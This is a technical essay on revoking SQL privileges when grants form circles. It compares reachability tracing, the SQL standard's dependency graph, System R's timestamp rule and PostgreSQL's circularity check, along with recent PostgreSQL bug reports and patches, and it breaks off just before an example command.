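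If every grant had support before the revocation, the system doesn't need to search the whole graph. After it deletes a grant to *v*, only *v* and the users *v* reaches through further grants can lose the privilege, because everyone else has a path that did not use the deleted grant. The system can collect these users, leaving out the owner, and find the grants they received from outside the group. It then traces onward from those grants to see who keeps the privilege. When A revokes its grant to C in the example, the group is C and D, and B's grant enters it from outside. When B revokes as well, no grant enters the group, and C and D both lose the privilege. This avoids most of the searching in a large graph where most revocations affect few users.

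An administrator can also revoke several grants and run one search at the end. The order of the revocations doesn't matter as long as nobody makes a new grant in between, because further revocations can't restore support that a grant has lost.

The system should not postpone the search for long, because a new grant can make orphaned grants effective again. Suppose the system leaves C→D and D→C in the record after B's revocation, and O later grants the privilege to C again. D can then read the table again through C, although O decided only about C. If the system had deleted the two orphaned grants at once, C would have to make a new grant before D could read the table.

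### The dependency graph in the SQL standard

The SQL standard states the reachability rule using a second graph, in which each node is a grant. It calls the record of a grant a privilege descriptor. An arc leads from one descriptor to another if the first grant permitted the second.

ISO/IEC (1999), the two international bodies that publish the standard, set out the conditions for such an arc. For ordinary grants, a descriptor *D* directly depends on a descriptor *P* if all of the following hold:

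- *P* carries the grant option;
- the grantee of *P* is the grantor of *D*, or *P* is a grant to PUBLIC, or the grantor of *D* is a role that can use the privileges of *P*'s grantee;
- *P* and *D* concern the same action on the same object.

The first condition means that a grant without the option never has an outgoing arc to another user's grant. The graph's structure therefore guarantees that every grant in a path except the last carries the option.

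The dependency graph for the six-grant example has seven nodes, one for each grant and one for O's own privilege, and eight arcs. Three arcs end at C→D because C had the option from A, B and D, any of which would have permitted the grant. One arc leads from C→D to D→C and another leads back, so the circle is still visible. In general, a user who has received the option *i* times and made *j* grants contributes *i* × *j* arcs. The dependency graph can therefore be much larger than the grant graph, and a system can get the same result with less work by tracing the grant graph.

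In the standard, a descriptor is independent if its node has no incoming arcs. The descriptors that match a REVOKE command are called identified. Another descriptor is abandoned if it is not independent and every path to it from an independent descriptor goes through an identified one. Under the full rule, paths through some descriptors that keep the privilege but lose the grant option also don't count, which matters mainly for views.

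When B revokes its grant to C, after A has revoked its own grant to C, B→C is the identified descriptor. Every path from O's own privilege to C→D or D→C goes through B→C, so both descriptors are abandoned. The two arcs between C→D and D→C don't change this, because a path has to start at an independent node and neither descriptor is one.

CASCADE deletes the abandoned descriptors together with the identified ones. RESTRICT needs the same search, because the system must refuse a revocation that would leave any descriptor abandoned. In the example, A's revocation would succeed under RESTRICT because B still supports C. B's later revocation would fail because C→D and D→C would be abandoned. The local test would allow B's revocation because C would still have D's grant.

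If only RESTRICT is available, users have to revoke the grants in a circle in the right order. D must first revoke its grant to C, because that grant depends on C's grant to D. Then C can revoke its grant to D, and B can revoke last. Some products may have only RESTRICT, since Microsoft quotes a rule that CASCADE requires an optional feature called "Extended REVOKE statement".

#### The grantor _SYSTEM

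For an ordinary table, every path starts at the grant from _SYSTEM to the owner. _SYSTEM is not a user and nobody can grant it a privilege, so no earlier grant can have permitted this one. The owner's descriptor therefore has no incoming arcs and is independent. If A grants the privilege back to O, the new descriptor depends on O's grant to A, but O's original descriptor remains independent.

PostgreSQL's convention, in which owners grant the privileges to themselves, would not fit this definition. A grant from O to O would permit itself, so it would have an incoming arc and not be independent. A system that records ownership this way has to treat the owner as a special case, which it can do by starting the search at the owner, whatever grants the owner appears to have received.

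In the ISO/IEC standard, whoever creates a role likewise receives it from _SYSTEM, with the right to grant it to others. The standard prohibits a role from containing itself, directly or through other roles. Its rules for granting privileges don't prohibit circles, so the revoke statement needs a rule that works with circular grants.

But a grant from _SYSTEM isn't always independent. The owner of a view also receives privileges on it from _SYSTEM, and these depend on the owner's privileges on the underlying tables. The standard treats the view as abandoned if its owner would lose the right to read any of those tables, whereas a holder keeps an ordinary privilege as long as one path remains.

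When someone grants a privilege to PUBLIC with the grant option, the condition on PUBLIC, as worded, makes that descriptor permit every grant of the same privilege on the same table, whoever the grantor is. That includes the grant from _SYSTEM to the owner. The owner's descriptor then has an incoming arc, so no independent node remains for that privilege, and the next revocation would leave every grant of it abandoned, including the owner's. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this. A system that follows the standard has to exempt the owner's privileges from the condition.

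#### Other statements of the rule

Fujitsu also uses the word "abandoned" in the manual for its SESAM/SQL database, but defines it differently. Under its definition, a privilege is abandoned if it still exists although its grantor no longer has it, or if it derives from an abandoned privilege. This gives the same result as the standard on a chain, but not with circular grants. When C and D still have the privilege only from each other, neither grant meets Fujitsu's definition, whereas the standard counts both as abandoned because no path connects them to the owner. Fujitsu describes abandoned privileges as hypothetical, since SESAM/SQL prevents them from arising, and the software may well use a stricter test than the manual.

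Database textbooks teach the rule with grant diagrams. Each node represents a user and a privilege. One star on a node means the user has the grant option, and two stars mean the user owns the object. A user who holds a privilege both with and without the grant option has two nodes. Arrows lead from the grantor's node to the grantee's, and only nodes with stars have outgoing arrows.

Revoking a grant removes its arrow and then deletes every node that has no path from an ownership node, which has two stars. In the earlier example where B withheld the option, C has a plain node with an arrow from B, and a starred node with arrows to and from D's starred node. After A's revocation, no path from O's node reaches either starred node, so both disappear, but C's plain node stays. The diagram makes it hard to confuse C's valid right to read with the grant option that C has only from D.

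### Holders who support each other in good faith

Circular privileges can arise innocently, although Griffiths and Wade describe them as the result of "a collusion of users". Suppose C and D prepare a monthly report together. C gives D the privilege to read the table so that D can stand in for C. D later runs a script that grants the same privilege to everyone on the team, including C. When A and B then leave the project and revoke their grants to C, both C and D lose access.

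D has reason to complain. Nobody has accused D of anything, and C, the only person who granted D the privilege, has not revoked that grant. If grantors are responsible for their own grants, as when there are several independent grantors, it seems unfair that B can undo C's decision about D.

But C could only decide how to use authority that came from others. If C and D had granted each other the privilege before either had received it from anyone else, the system would have rejected both commands. Their grants to each other therefore can't sustain the privilege after A and B have revoked theirs. C still had an independent source after A's revocation, but D has none now.

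In a plain chain, where D never granted the privilege to C, D would lose it when C does, just as Yusuf lost his rights when the owner revoked the grant to Xenia. D has done nothing wrong in that case either. Anyone who accepts that result needs to explain why D's grant to C should change it, since D passed on only what C had already given D.

A system can't make an exception for honest users, because the grants of two honest colleagues look the same as those of two people trying to keep access they expect to lose.

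The two possible mistakes also differ in how easily people notice them. If D loses access that D should have kept, D finds out at the next attempt to read the table and can ask for a new grant. If C and D keep access that they should have lost, nothing stops working, and the owner may never find out. Losing access can still do more harm, for example when a doctor needs a hospital record at once. A hospital system could have a separate procedure for emergencies, which would protect all the doctors who need it, whether or not they had granted each other privileges.

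D's complaint is a good reason to tell people what a revocation will do. B could try the command with RESTRICT first. The system would refuse it, and B would learn that other grants depend on C's. If B is willing to let D keep the privilege, B can grant it to D directly before revoking C's.

*An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) proposed a noncascading revoke command, which takes the privilege from one user without recursively revoking the grants that user made. Under the reachability rule, those grants still need a path from the owner, so someone with valid authority has to replace C as D's grantor, and B is the obvious choice.

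If B becomes D's grantor and D keeps the grant option, D's old circular grant to C has support again through the path O→B→D→C, so C still has the privilege that B meant to take away. To spare D without restoring C's privilege, B has to give D the privilege without the grant option or make sure that D's grant to C is also revoked.

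## Whether support must be older than the grant it supports

Tracing ignores the order of grants. In the six-grant example, C granted the privilege to D at time 40, but B did not grant it to C until time 60. When A revokes its grant to C, a system that uses tracing lets D keep the privilege through the path O→B→C→D, even though B had not yet granted the privilege to C when C granted it to D. Griffiths and Wade chose a stricter rule, under which D loses the privilege.

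### From replaying the grants to comparing their times

The stricter rule follows from their definition of a revoked grant as one that was never made. If a system replays the remaining grants in order, a grant from the owner always succeeds, and a grant from any other user succeeds only if that user already has the grant option at that point. In the notation used earlier, a grant (*u*, *v*, *g*, *t*) therefore survives if and only if one of these conditions holds:

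- *u* is the owner;
- there is a surviving grant (*w*, *u*, 1, *s*) with *s* < *t*.

This is the timestamp rule. Users other than the owner keep the privilege if at least one grant to them survives.

Bertino and colleagues express the same rule with authorisation chains, which are paths of grants in which each grant is later than the one before it. A grant may stay only if it is the last grant in such a chain. They treat the owner's privilege as a grant from the system, dated to the table's creation, so it is older than every other grant.

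This rule excludes circles of users who support only each other, because the oldest grant in such a circle would need an older one to support it, and the circle contains none. More generally, every surviving grant traces back to the owner. If the owner didn't make a surviving grant, a strictly older surviving grant must support it. If the owner didn't make that one either, it needs one that is older still. The number of grants is finite, so this chain has to end, and it can end only at a grant from the owner.

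Without timestamps, circular grants allowed two answers to who may grant the privilege, and the local test accepted the wrong one. The timestamp rule allows only one answer, because the system can decide the grants from oldest to newest, with each decision depending only on earlier ones. The system can therefore compare timestamps locally without searching the graph from the owner.

The proof fails if two grants with the same timestamp can support each other. Griffiths and Wade therefore require each GRANT command to have a later timestamp than the one before it. They allow timestamps to come from either real time or a counter that the system maintains. A counter is safer because setting a clock back can give a legitimate grant an earlier timestamp than the grant that permitted it, and a later revocation may then delete the legitimate grant.

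A member can't use a group's privilege before joining the group, so in the model of Bertino and colleagues, a grant to a group counts for a member from the time of the grant or the time of joining, whichever is later. If a group receives the privilege at time 70 and a user joins at time 80, the grant to the group can support only what that user grants after time 80. A user may also belong to a group through several chains of subgroups. Each chain counts from the time its most recent link was added, and the user's membership dates from the earliest of these times.

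### The rule on the six-grant example

Griffiths and Wade implement the rule with a recursive procedure:

1. Delete the revoked grant.
2. Find the oldest remaining grant that gives the grantee the grant option, and call its time *m*. If there is none, let *m* be the current time.
3. Revoke, in the same way, every grant that the grantee made before *m*.

Suppose A revokes its grant to C at time 70. C still has grants from D, made at time 50, and from B, made at time 60, so *m* is 50. C granted the privilege to D at time 40, before *m*, so the system revokes that grant. D has no other source, so *m* for D is 70, the time of the revocation, and the system revokes D's grant to C. C keeps the privilege through B, and D loses it.

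Replaying the five remaining grants gives the same result:

| Time | Grant | Outcome in the replay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | O→A | succeeds |
| 20 | O→B | succeeds |
| 40 | C→D | fails, because C has nothing to grant yet |
| 50 | D→C | fails, because D has nothing to grant |
| 60 | B→C | succeeds |

The timestamp rule leaves three grants in the record, while tracing leaves all five.

Griffiths and Wade give an example in which one revocation affects some of a user's privileges differently from others (names added here). Alice, Bob and Carol each grant Xenia some privileges on the employee table, all with the grant option. At time 25, Xenia grants Yusuf read, insert and delete privileges. At time 35, Bob revokes everything he granted to Xenia.

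| Privilege | Alice's grant | Bob's grant, revoked | Carol's grant | Oldest remaining | Xenia's grant to Yusuf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 15 | 20 | 30 | 15 | stays |
| Insert | 15 | none | none | 15 | stays |
| Delete | none | 20 | 30 | 30 | revoked |

Xenia can still delete rows, and let others delete them, because of Carol's grant. Yusuf can no longer delete rows, because Xenia granted him that privilege five time units before Carol granted it to her.

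The procedure needs three passes on Griffiths and Wade's circular example from the previous section, in which A revokes its grant to X after X and Y have granted the privileges to each other and X has also granted them to Z. On the first pass, X still has Y's grant from time 15, so the system revokes X's older grant to Y but keeps X's newer grant to Z. On the second pass, Y has no source left, so the system revokes Y's grant to X. On the third pass, X has no source left, so the system revokes X's grant to Z.

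After the first pass, Z's privilege depends on circular grants, as it would under the local test. Comparing the grants' times is enough to break the circle, because if Y had no other source for the privilege, X's grant to Y must be older than Y's grant back to X.

### Why the system must store repeated grants

A grantor may grant the same privilege to the same person twice. Griffiths and Wade decided that the system should then keep the earlier time and ignore the later grant. Keeping only the later time would cause errors. Suppose A repeats its grant to C at time 65 in the six-grant example, and the system replaces the original time, 30, with 65. If B then revokes its grant to C, the oldest remaining grant to C on record is D's, from time 50. The system therefore deletes C's grant to D, made at time 40, although A's original grant supports it.

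But keeping only the earlier time causes errors too, as Ronald Fagin showed in *On an Authorization Mechanism* (1978). Suppose the six-grant example has one grant added: C repeats its grant to D at time 65, after receiving B's grant. A then revokes its grant to C at time 70. In the replay, C's attempt at time 40 fails, but B's grant at time 60 and C's second grant to D at time 65 both succeed, so by the definition D should keep the privilege. System R, however, has a record of only the grant from time 40. It deletes that grant for lack of older support, and D loses the privilege.

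Fagin's correction stores every repeated grant with its own time, and he proved that the mechanism is then correct. Storing only the earliest and latest grants would not be enough. If C grants the privilege to D at times 40, 65 and 75, and D grants it to someone else at time 70, only C's grant at time 65 can support D's grant after A's revocation.

According to slides from Purdue University, one REVOKE statement removes all of a grantor's repeated grants of a privilege to the same grantee, even when each is stored separately. The replay must then leave out all of these grants.

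Under tracing, repeating a grant makes no difference. For each grantor and grantee, the system needs at most one record with the grant option and one without, and it doesn't need grant times to decide who keeps the privilege.

### Finding the grants that can never matter

A system that keeps every repeat accumulates grants that no longer have any effect, whatever anyone revokes later. For example, D's grant to C in the six-grant example can be valid only if C already had the grant option from an older grant, so it never gives C anything new. Weems (1990) studied such grants in *Redundant information in an authorization mechanism*. Finding them under the timestamp rule is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case in a manageable time as the number of grants grows.

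If no grantor has repeated a grant, a grant to C is useless exactly when every time-ordered path that ends with it has already passed through C. The system can check this with one search per grant.

Repeated grants make this hard, as a constructed case shows. Suppose *n* users, including the owner, make grants in *n* − 1 rounds. In every round, each user who received the grant option in an earlier round grants the privilege, with the option, to the same people as before. All grants in a round have the same timestamp, so the privilege can move only one step per round. With distinct timestamps, the construction is longer but the result is the same. A user X grants the privilege to Y, who is not one of the *n* users, after round *n* − 2 and again after round *n* − 1. Y gets the privilege from no one else.

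X's second grant to Y matters only if some set of revocations would leave X without support until round *n* − 1. Each revocation removes all of one grantor's repeats to one grantee, so when support reaches X depends only on the length of the shortest remaining path from the owner to X. For support to arrive as late as round *n* − 1, that path must have *n* − 1 grants, so it visits each of the *n* users exactly once. If the original graph contains such a path, revoking all the other grants among the *n* users leaves only that path. Deciding whether X's second grant is useless therefore means deciding whether the graph contains a path from the owner to X that visits every user exactly once. This is the Hamiltonian path problem, which is NP-complete.

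This result is a small drawback in practice, because a useless grant takes up space but gives nobody any access. A system can delete the obvious cases and keep the rest. The difficulty matters more to an administrator who wants to know which grants in a long record still have an effect.

### Past permission or present permission

Every time-ordered path is also a grant path, so tracing keeps every grant that the timestamp rule keeps, while the timestamp rule may remove more. Under both rules, a person needs a path from the owner to keep a privilege. The rules give different results for people like D, whom the owner still reaches, but only through paths where some grant is older than the grant supporting it.

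The case for history is that D received the privilege because of A. If A granted it to C by mistake, D's access results from that mistake, and a complete correction should remove it. B later allowed C to choose further readers, but C had already chosen D, and B may never have heard of D. Under tracing, B's grant to C also supports everything C granted before it.

Another advantage of the definition is that the time of the revocation makes no difference. Suppose A revokes its grant to C at time 55 instead of time 70. C and D then have no other path from the owner, so both lose the privilege under either rule, and B's grant at time 60 restores it only to C. Under the timestamp rule, the result is the same as when A revokes at time 70. Under tracing, D keeps the privilege if A revokes after B's grant and loses it if A revokes before, although neither A nor B has made any decision about D.

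However, D's loss under the timestamp rule does not reflect anyone's present wishes either. C has not revoked D's privilege, and B's grant allows C to give it to D again at time 71. If C does, D regains the access that tracing would have preserved. The timestamp rule therefore gives no lasting protection against D, who has no access only until C repeats the earlier grant.

This is a serious problem when one grantor takes over from another. Suppose A is leaving a project and B is to replace A as the person who authorises C. B makes its grant at time 60, and A revokes at time 70. C keeps the privilege, but D, who received it from C before time 60, loses it. Making B's grant earlier in the handover would not help, because a replacement is always newer than the grants that already depend on the original. For D to keep access, C has to repeat its grant to D between times 60 and 70. If D has granted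 the privilege to others, D must repeat those grants after C does, and so on down the chain. In System R as published, even this precaution fails, because the system ignores repeated grants.

Bertino and colleagues describe similar disruption when a user is promoted. Revoking the user's old privileges also revokes all the grants the user made with them, which someone then has to issue again. Application programs that depended on those grants stop working. Bertino and colleagues object to the cascade itself, and their noncascading command avoids it by making the revoker the grantor of the dependent grants. They keep timestamps, which they call "necessary to prevent cycles among authorizations". Timestamps are enough to prevent cycles, but tracing removes unsupported circles without them.

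One of their examples shows how much the timestamp rule adds to the disruption (names added). Dana receives the privilege from one grantor at time 40 and from another at time 60, both of whom have valid support. She grants it to Emil at time 50 and to Farah at time 70, and Emil grants it to Gina at time 80. When the first grantor revokes, Dana and Farah keep the privilege, but Emil and Gina lose it because Dana's grant to Emil is older than her remaining support. With tracing, nobody would have lost the privilege.

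Views can disappear for the same reason. Under Griffiths and Wade's rules, the system drops a view if its creator has no remaining grant on the underlying table that is older than the view. If C had defined a view at time 45, A's revocation would delete it, although C could still read the table and define the same view again.

The timestamp rule is also a poor way to undo the grants of someone who has proved untrustworthy, because the time of a grant is no evidence of whether it was made in good faith. If A revokes C's privilege because C leaked the table, D loses the privilege that C granted at time 40, but anyone who received it from C at time 65 keeps it through B's grant to C.

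Tracing is the better default because it lets people prepare a handover, and an administrator can check the result against the grants now in force without knowing their order. Its weakness is that a later grant can support an older one that nobody has reconsidered. When B grants to C at time 60, a system can reduce that weakness by showing B which existing grants the new one would support. The timestamp rule made more sense for System R, whose designers wanted to avoid an explicit search of the graph.

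### What the SQL standard and Db2 do

The SQL standard lets a later grant support an earlier one, which the timestamp rule forbids. None of the standard's conditions for one grant to depend on another mentions time. The dependency graph for the six-grant example has eight arcs. If the standard also required the supporting grant to be older, the arcs from D→C to C→D and from B→C to C→D would disappear, and the graph would no longer contain a circle. On this point, the description of the System R mechanism as essentially unchanged in later databases is too strong.

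IBM, where Griffiths and Wade did their work, still uses the order of grants in Db2 for z/OS, its mainframe database. According to IBM's *REVOKE statement*, when U1 revokes a privilege from U2, U3 also loses it only if U2 granted it to U3 and nobody had granted it to U2 before U1 did. There is an exception for certain administrators. In the six-grant example, nobody had granted the privilege to C before A did, so A's revocation spreads to D, as it does under the timestamp rule.

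As worded, however, this condition compares the other grants to U2 with the revoker's grant, whereas System R compares them with U2's grant to U3. The results differ when U2 receives another grant after the revoker's but before granting to U3. Suppose Alice grants Xenia a privilege at time 30, Bob grants it to her at time 35, and Xenia grants it to Yusuf at time 40. If Alice revokes her grant, System R's rule lets Yusuf keep the privilege, because Bob's grant is older than Xenia's. IBM's condition would take it from him, because nobody granted it to Xenia before Alice did. The manual's wording may be a simplification of what the software does.

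An IBM notice about a fault in a related tool is further evidence that the timing of grants matters in Db2. The tool predicts which privileges a revocation will remove, and it had wrongly included some grants with older timestamps.

Db2 for z/OS also lets the revoker decide whether a revocation spreads. According to IBM's *REVOKE statement (table or view privileges)*, INCLUDING DEPENDENT PRIVILEGES extends the revocation to grants made by the user losing the privilege, while NOT INCLUDING DEPENDENT PRIVILEGES leaves those grants in place.

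IBM's separate Db2 product for other operating systems behaves differently. IBM's *DB2 Version 9.7 for Linux, UNIX, and Windows*, which documents an old release, states that a revocation does not spread to those who received the privilege from the user who loses it. Even on a plain chain, if Xenia lost the privilege, Yusuf would keep the grant she had made to him. Xenia could not have revoked that grant even while she still had the grant option, because in that release a user needs the CONTROL privilege or an administrative authority to revoke any grant, including their own.

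## Refusing circular grants when they are made

The local test takes little computation and fails only on circular grants, so a system can keep using it for revocations if the system refuses every grant that would close a circle. PostgreSQL took this approach in 2004. Its source code is public, so anyone can trace by hand how its check handles each grant.

### How PostgreSQL came to its check

Revocations in PostgreSQL 7.4 had the opposite fault of removing too much. Lane gave an example (names added) in *Bogus permissions display in 7.4*, a 2004 thread on the developers' mailing list. An owner grants a privilege to Bob and Carol, who both grant it to Dana, and Dana grants it to Emil. The owner then revokes Bob's privilege. PostgreSQL correctly deleted Bob's grant to Dana and kept Carol's, but it also deleted Dana's grant to Emil, although Dana still had the privilege from Carol.

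Lane considered recording where each grantor's authority came from. He rejected this as too messy, partly because Dana would have to state whether her grant relied on Bob's or Carol's. Instead he changed the cascade so that it first looks for another source. Under this local test, the cascade stops at Dana if she still has the grant option from someone else.

The old rule removed too much, but circular grants could not prevent a revocation, because the cascade never stopped at a holder who had another grant. While writing the change, Lane noticed that the new rule would let holders make their privileges irrevocable by granting them in a circle or to themselves.

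Lane therefore added a check that PostgreSQL carries out before it records a grant with the grant option:

1. Copy the list of grants on the object.
2. In the copy, delete every grant that gives the would-be grantee the grant option, together with everything that depends on those grants.
3. See whether the would-be grantor still has the grant option in the copy. If not, refuse the new grant.

A grantor who loses the option in step 2 must have got it from the grantee, directly or through others. PostgreSQL then reports that "grant options cannot be granted back to your own grantor". It skips the check when the owner is the grantor, because the owner always has the option.

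In the six-grant example, O makes the first two grants, so the check starts with A's grant to C:

| Time | Proposed grant | Deleted from the copy | Grantor's remaining source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A→C | nothing | O | accepted |
| 40 | C→D | nothing | A | accepted |
| 50 | D→C | A→C, then C→D | none | refused |
| 60 | B→C | A→C, then C→D | O | accepted |

PostgreSQL ends up with five grants instead of six. When A and then B revoke their grants to C, the local test finds no other grant to C, and the cascade deletes C's grant to D. The local test failed in this case when D's grant to C was on record.

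D could still grant C read access to the table without the grant option, because the check doesn't apply to such grants. This is safe because C has no grant option left after A and B revoke, so the cascade deletes C's grant to D and then D's grant to C.

### Four grants that defeat the check

The check establishes that, at the time of the grant, the grantor has a source that doesn't depend on the grantee. The grantor may lose that source later, and PostgreSQL does not repeat the check when someone revokes a privilege.

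Suppose O grants the privilege to A and B, who then grant it to each other, all with the grant option:

| Proposed grant | Deleted from the copy | Grantor's remaining source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O→A | no check, because O is the owner | – | accepted |
| O→B | no check, because O is the owner | – | accepted |
| A→B | O→B | O | accepted |
| B→A | O→A, then A→B | O | accepted |

PostgreSQL correctly accepts B's grant to A, since B's authority comes from O and not from A, but the graph now contains a circle. When O revokes its grant to A, the local test finds B's grant to A and changes nothing else. When O then revokes its grant to B, the test finds A's grant to B and again changes nothing else. A and B can still read the table and let others read it, although no grant path from O leads to either of them.

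O gets no warning, even with RESTRICT, because PostgreSQL first checks for another source and, if it finds one, doesn't check for dependent grants.

This counterexample was derived from the published design, not observed on a running server. It agrees with a hand trace of check_circularity, which checks for circular grants, and recursive_revoke, which cascades the revocation. Both functions are in acl.c in PostgreSQL's development version as of 23 November 2026.

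Champion (2026), a PostgreSQL developer, had already written on 8 July, in *REVOKE's CASCADE protection doesn't work with INHERITed table owners*, that he was not sure whether check_circularity prevents cycles correctly. This doubt was separate from the fault he was trying to repair. He gave no example, and his reviewer answered that he had not examined the question either.

The same gap can defeat a single revocation. Suppose O grants the privilege only to M, M grants it to A and B, and A and B grant it to each other. Every grant passes the check, because A and B each have M's grant when they make their own. O then revokes its grant to M with CASCADE. PostgreSQL deletes M's grants to A and B, but the cascade stops there because A and B still have each other's grants. Both keep the privilege, even though O has revoked the only grant it made. According to PostgreSQL's *REVOKE* page, a superuser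 can revoke all privileges, if necessary with CASCADE, because they all come ultimately from the owner. That reasoning fails here because the two remaining grants no longer depend on any grant from the owner.

A circle can also make later checks go wrong, because PostgreSQL uses the local test when it deletes grants from the copy. Suppose that, before O revokes anything, A grants the privilege back to M. All of A's authority comes from M, so PostgreSQL should refuse the grant. But deleting O's grant to M from the copy leaves A and B supporting each other, so A still appears to have the option and PostgreSQL accepts the grant. If O then revokes its grant to M, M keeps the privilege through A's grant, which Lane designed the check to prevent.

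### Role membership and the faults of 2025 and 2026

The faults that PostgreSQL's users have reported involve a different weakness, its handling of privileges that a role inherits from other roles. Both the check and the cascade use a function called aclmask to work out whether a role still has the grant option. This function counts inherited options as well as those granted to the role itself, and if the role is a member of the role that owns the object, it also counts the owner's automatic options. But a membership can end without any change to the grants on the object, so a grant that relied on it may lose its support unnoticed.

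Singla, in *Revoke role membership does not remove cascade privileges*, reported an upgrade that failed for this reason around September 2025. The fault occurs in versions 16 and 17, and perhaps in earlier ones:

1. user1 creates a database and grants all privileges on it to user2, with the grant option.
2. user2 tries to grant the same privileges to itself, and PostgreSQL refuses.
3. user1 makes user2 a member of user1.
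4. user2 tries again and succeeds, because it now inherits the owner's grant options.
5. user1 ends the membership, but user2's grant to itself stays on record.

An upgrade replays the recorded grants in the new version. There user2 is not a member of the owner's role, so PostgreSQL refuses the self-grant and the upgrade fails. Singla also noted that user2 can keep granting the privileges to others even after user1 revokes its grant to user2. By temporarily joining the owner's role, user2 has obtained the irrevocable self-grant that Lane wanted to prevent.

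On 24 June 2026, Champion reported a related fault in the cascade. A role named admins owns a table, and bob is a member of admins. The admins role grants bob all privileges with the grant option, and bob grants them to himself without it. An administrator then revokes bob's privileges without writing CASCADE. PostgreSQL should refuse, because bob's grant to himself depends on the grant being revoked. It does refuse on an otherwise identical table owned by a role that bob doesn't belong to, but on the table that admins owns, it carries out the revocation and leaves bob's grant to himself orphaned.

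The cause is again aclmask, which counts bob as still having the grant option because he inherits the owner's. While bob belongs to admins, he can read the table anyway, but if he later leaves, the orphaned grant still lets him read it.

Champion proposed that recursive_revoke use a related function, aclmask_direct, which ignores inherited options. He wanted the change in all supported versions. Ayush Tiwari pointed out in his review that PostgreSQL attributes a grant to a role other than the owner only if that role itself has the grant option. It therefore makes sense for revocation to apply the same standard.

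On 10 August, Reshke (2026), in *check_circularity does not prevent from creating circular grants*, described a case in which the membership is not in the owner's role. Role r1 owns a view and grants r2 and r3 the privilege to read it, both with the grant option. r2 is a member of r3. When r2 grants the privilege to itself, the check deletes r2's own option from the copy but leaves r3's. It then counts r3's option as r2's and accepts the self-grant. If someone later removes r2 from r3, the database can no longer be restored from a backup.

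Under Reshke's first repair, the check would have deleted the options of every role from which the would-be grantee inherits. Borodin (2026) objected the same day that this was too broad. Suppose the owner grants the option to A, B is a member of A, and A grants the option to B. These grants are not circular, and A's grant would remain valid if B left A. But because B inherits from A, the repaired check would delete A's option from the copy and then refuse A's grant for lack of that option.

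Borodin suggested aclmask_direct here too, and Reshke sent a revised patch within about an hour. The revised patch refuses r2's grant to itself but still accepts A's grant to B, because it doesn't remove A's option. Reshke then tested his patch against Champion's and found that neither fixes the other's case. Champion's patch prevents revocation from leaving orphaned grants, while Reshke's prevents holders from making the self-grant, so he concluded that PostgreSQL needs both.

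Neither patch would fix the problem in the four-grant example. A and B hold all their grant options directly and belong to no other role, so aclmask and aclmask_direct return the same results for them.

#### Why a stricter check can break a restore

Restoring a backup of a PostgreSQL database runs its GRANT commands again, so a stricter check applies to old grants as well as new ones. Tiwari (2026) raised this concern about changing check_circularity and, when Champion asked for an example, gave one on 9 July. In the example, one role is a member of the role that owns a table. The owner's role has granted the member the privilege to read the table, with the grant option, and the member has granted the same privilege to itself. Such a database currently restores without trouble as long as the membership lasts. With the stricter check, PostgreSQL would refuse the self-grant during the restore.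 Tiwari concluded that the backup and restore tools would have to change at the same time as the check.

His concern is a good reason to coordinate the two changes, but not to keep accepting such grants. A self-grant never gives its holder an independent source of the privilege, so a backup tool could omit it without taking valid access from anyone. If self-grants are kept, the restore fails anyway once the membership ends, as Singla found.

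Tracing the commands by hand, as before, shows that the check can block a restore even without role membership. After O revokes only its grant to A in the four-grant example, three grants remain: O→B, B→A and A→B. All of them have support, and PostgreSQL accepted each one when it was made. During a restore, A can't grant the privilege to B until B has granted it to A. But then A's only source is B, so the check refuses A's grant, and no order of the three commands works. A check that depends on which other grants exist can therefore refuse a grant it once accepted, because a backup doesn't reproduce the revoked grant that made it acceptable.

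#### Where the repairs stood

Champion's patch entered PostgreSQL's review process on 30 June 2026. By early August it had moved from the July review round to the September one, where it still needed review and had no committer to add it to the official code. On 23 November 2026, the development version of acl.c contained neither his patch nor Reshke's, and both check_circularity and recursive_revoke still called aclmask.

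### Circles of roles

The SQL standard fully bans circular grants only when they would make roles contain each other. If someone has granted the role analyst to the role manager, so that managers can do whatever analysts can, the 1999 ISO/IEC rules forbid granting manager to analyst. The ban rules out little of use, because two roles that contained each other would have the same privileges, and one role would be enough.

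This rule concerns which role contains which, not who granted a role to whom. The right to pass on a role is called the ADMIN OPTION and corresponds to the grant option. Two users who each have the role analyst with the ADMIN OPTION can still grant it to each other, because neither user is a role inside analyst.

PostgreSQL has to deal with both kinds of circle. In version 16, the change *Make role grant system more consistent with other privileges* brought role grants closer to the grant graph used so far. Earlier versions recorded only one grant of a given role to a given member, and a grant from a new grantor overwrote the old one. They did not track which role grants depended on which, so CASCADE had no effect on role membership. PostgreSQL now records each grantor's grant separately. A member keeps the role as long as one grant remains, and revoking someone's ADMIN OPTION also means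 revoking the grants that depended on it. Roles have no owners, so the first superuser of the database system serves in place of an owner as the source of all role grants.

The same change added a version of Lane's check for the ADMIN OPTION. PostgreSQL refuses a new grant if removing every grant of the role to the would-be grantee would leave the grantor without the ADMIN OPTION. It also lets only one session at a time change the grants of a role, because two grants that are harmless separately could otherwise pass the check at the same moment and form a circle.

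According to a comment in the code, the check is meant to keep the chains of grants free of circles so that CASCADE can always clean up, but it does not achieve this. If the first superuser grants a role to A and B with the ADMIN OPTION, A and B can then grant it to each other, since each has a source that doesn't depend on the other. If revocation stops wherever another ADMIN OPTION remains, as it does for ordinary privileges, A and B can keep the role even after the superuser revokes both original grants.

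A ban on all circular grants can refuse too much if it treats different relations as one. Johnston (2023), in *Re: CREATE ROLE bug?*, suspected that PostgreSQL's ban on circular memberships does this. A role may be entitled to administer another role without inheriting its privileges. Johnston suggested checking for circles of administration and circles of inheritance separately, so that a circle combining the two could be allowed. Suppose role A administers role R but does not inherit from it, and a new grant would make R inherit from A. Neither role would inherit from itself or administer itself, so there is no reason to refuse the grant.

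### Revoking in another grantor's name

Once A and B in the four-grant example hold the privilege only through each other's grants, someone has to revoke one of those grants. If A revokes its grant to B with CASCADE, PostgreSQL also deletes B's grant to A, because B has no other source for the privilege. But A has no reason to issue that command, and until recently an administrator could not issue it on A's behalf by naming A as the grantor.

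For ordinary privileges, PostgreSQL accepted the clause GRANTED BY only with the name of the current role, and then ignored it and selected the grantor by its own rules. For a superuser, it selected the owner, even if the command named the right grantor, as in the thread *Revoke Connect Privilege from Database not working*. An administrator could get around this by switching to the grantor's role first.

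Bossart (2026), in *Allow choosing specific grantors via GRANT/REVOKE ... GRANTED BY*, announced the change that made the clause work, on 19 March. Users can now name any role whose privileges they inherit. In the four-grant example, a superuser can break the circle with this command:

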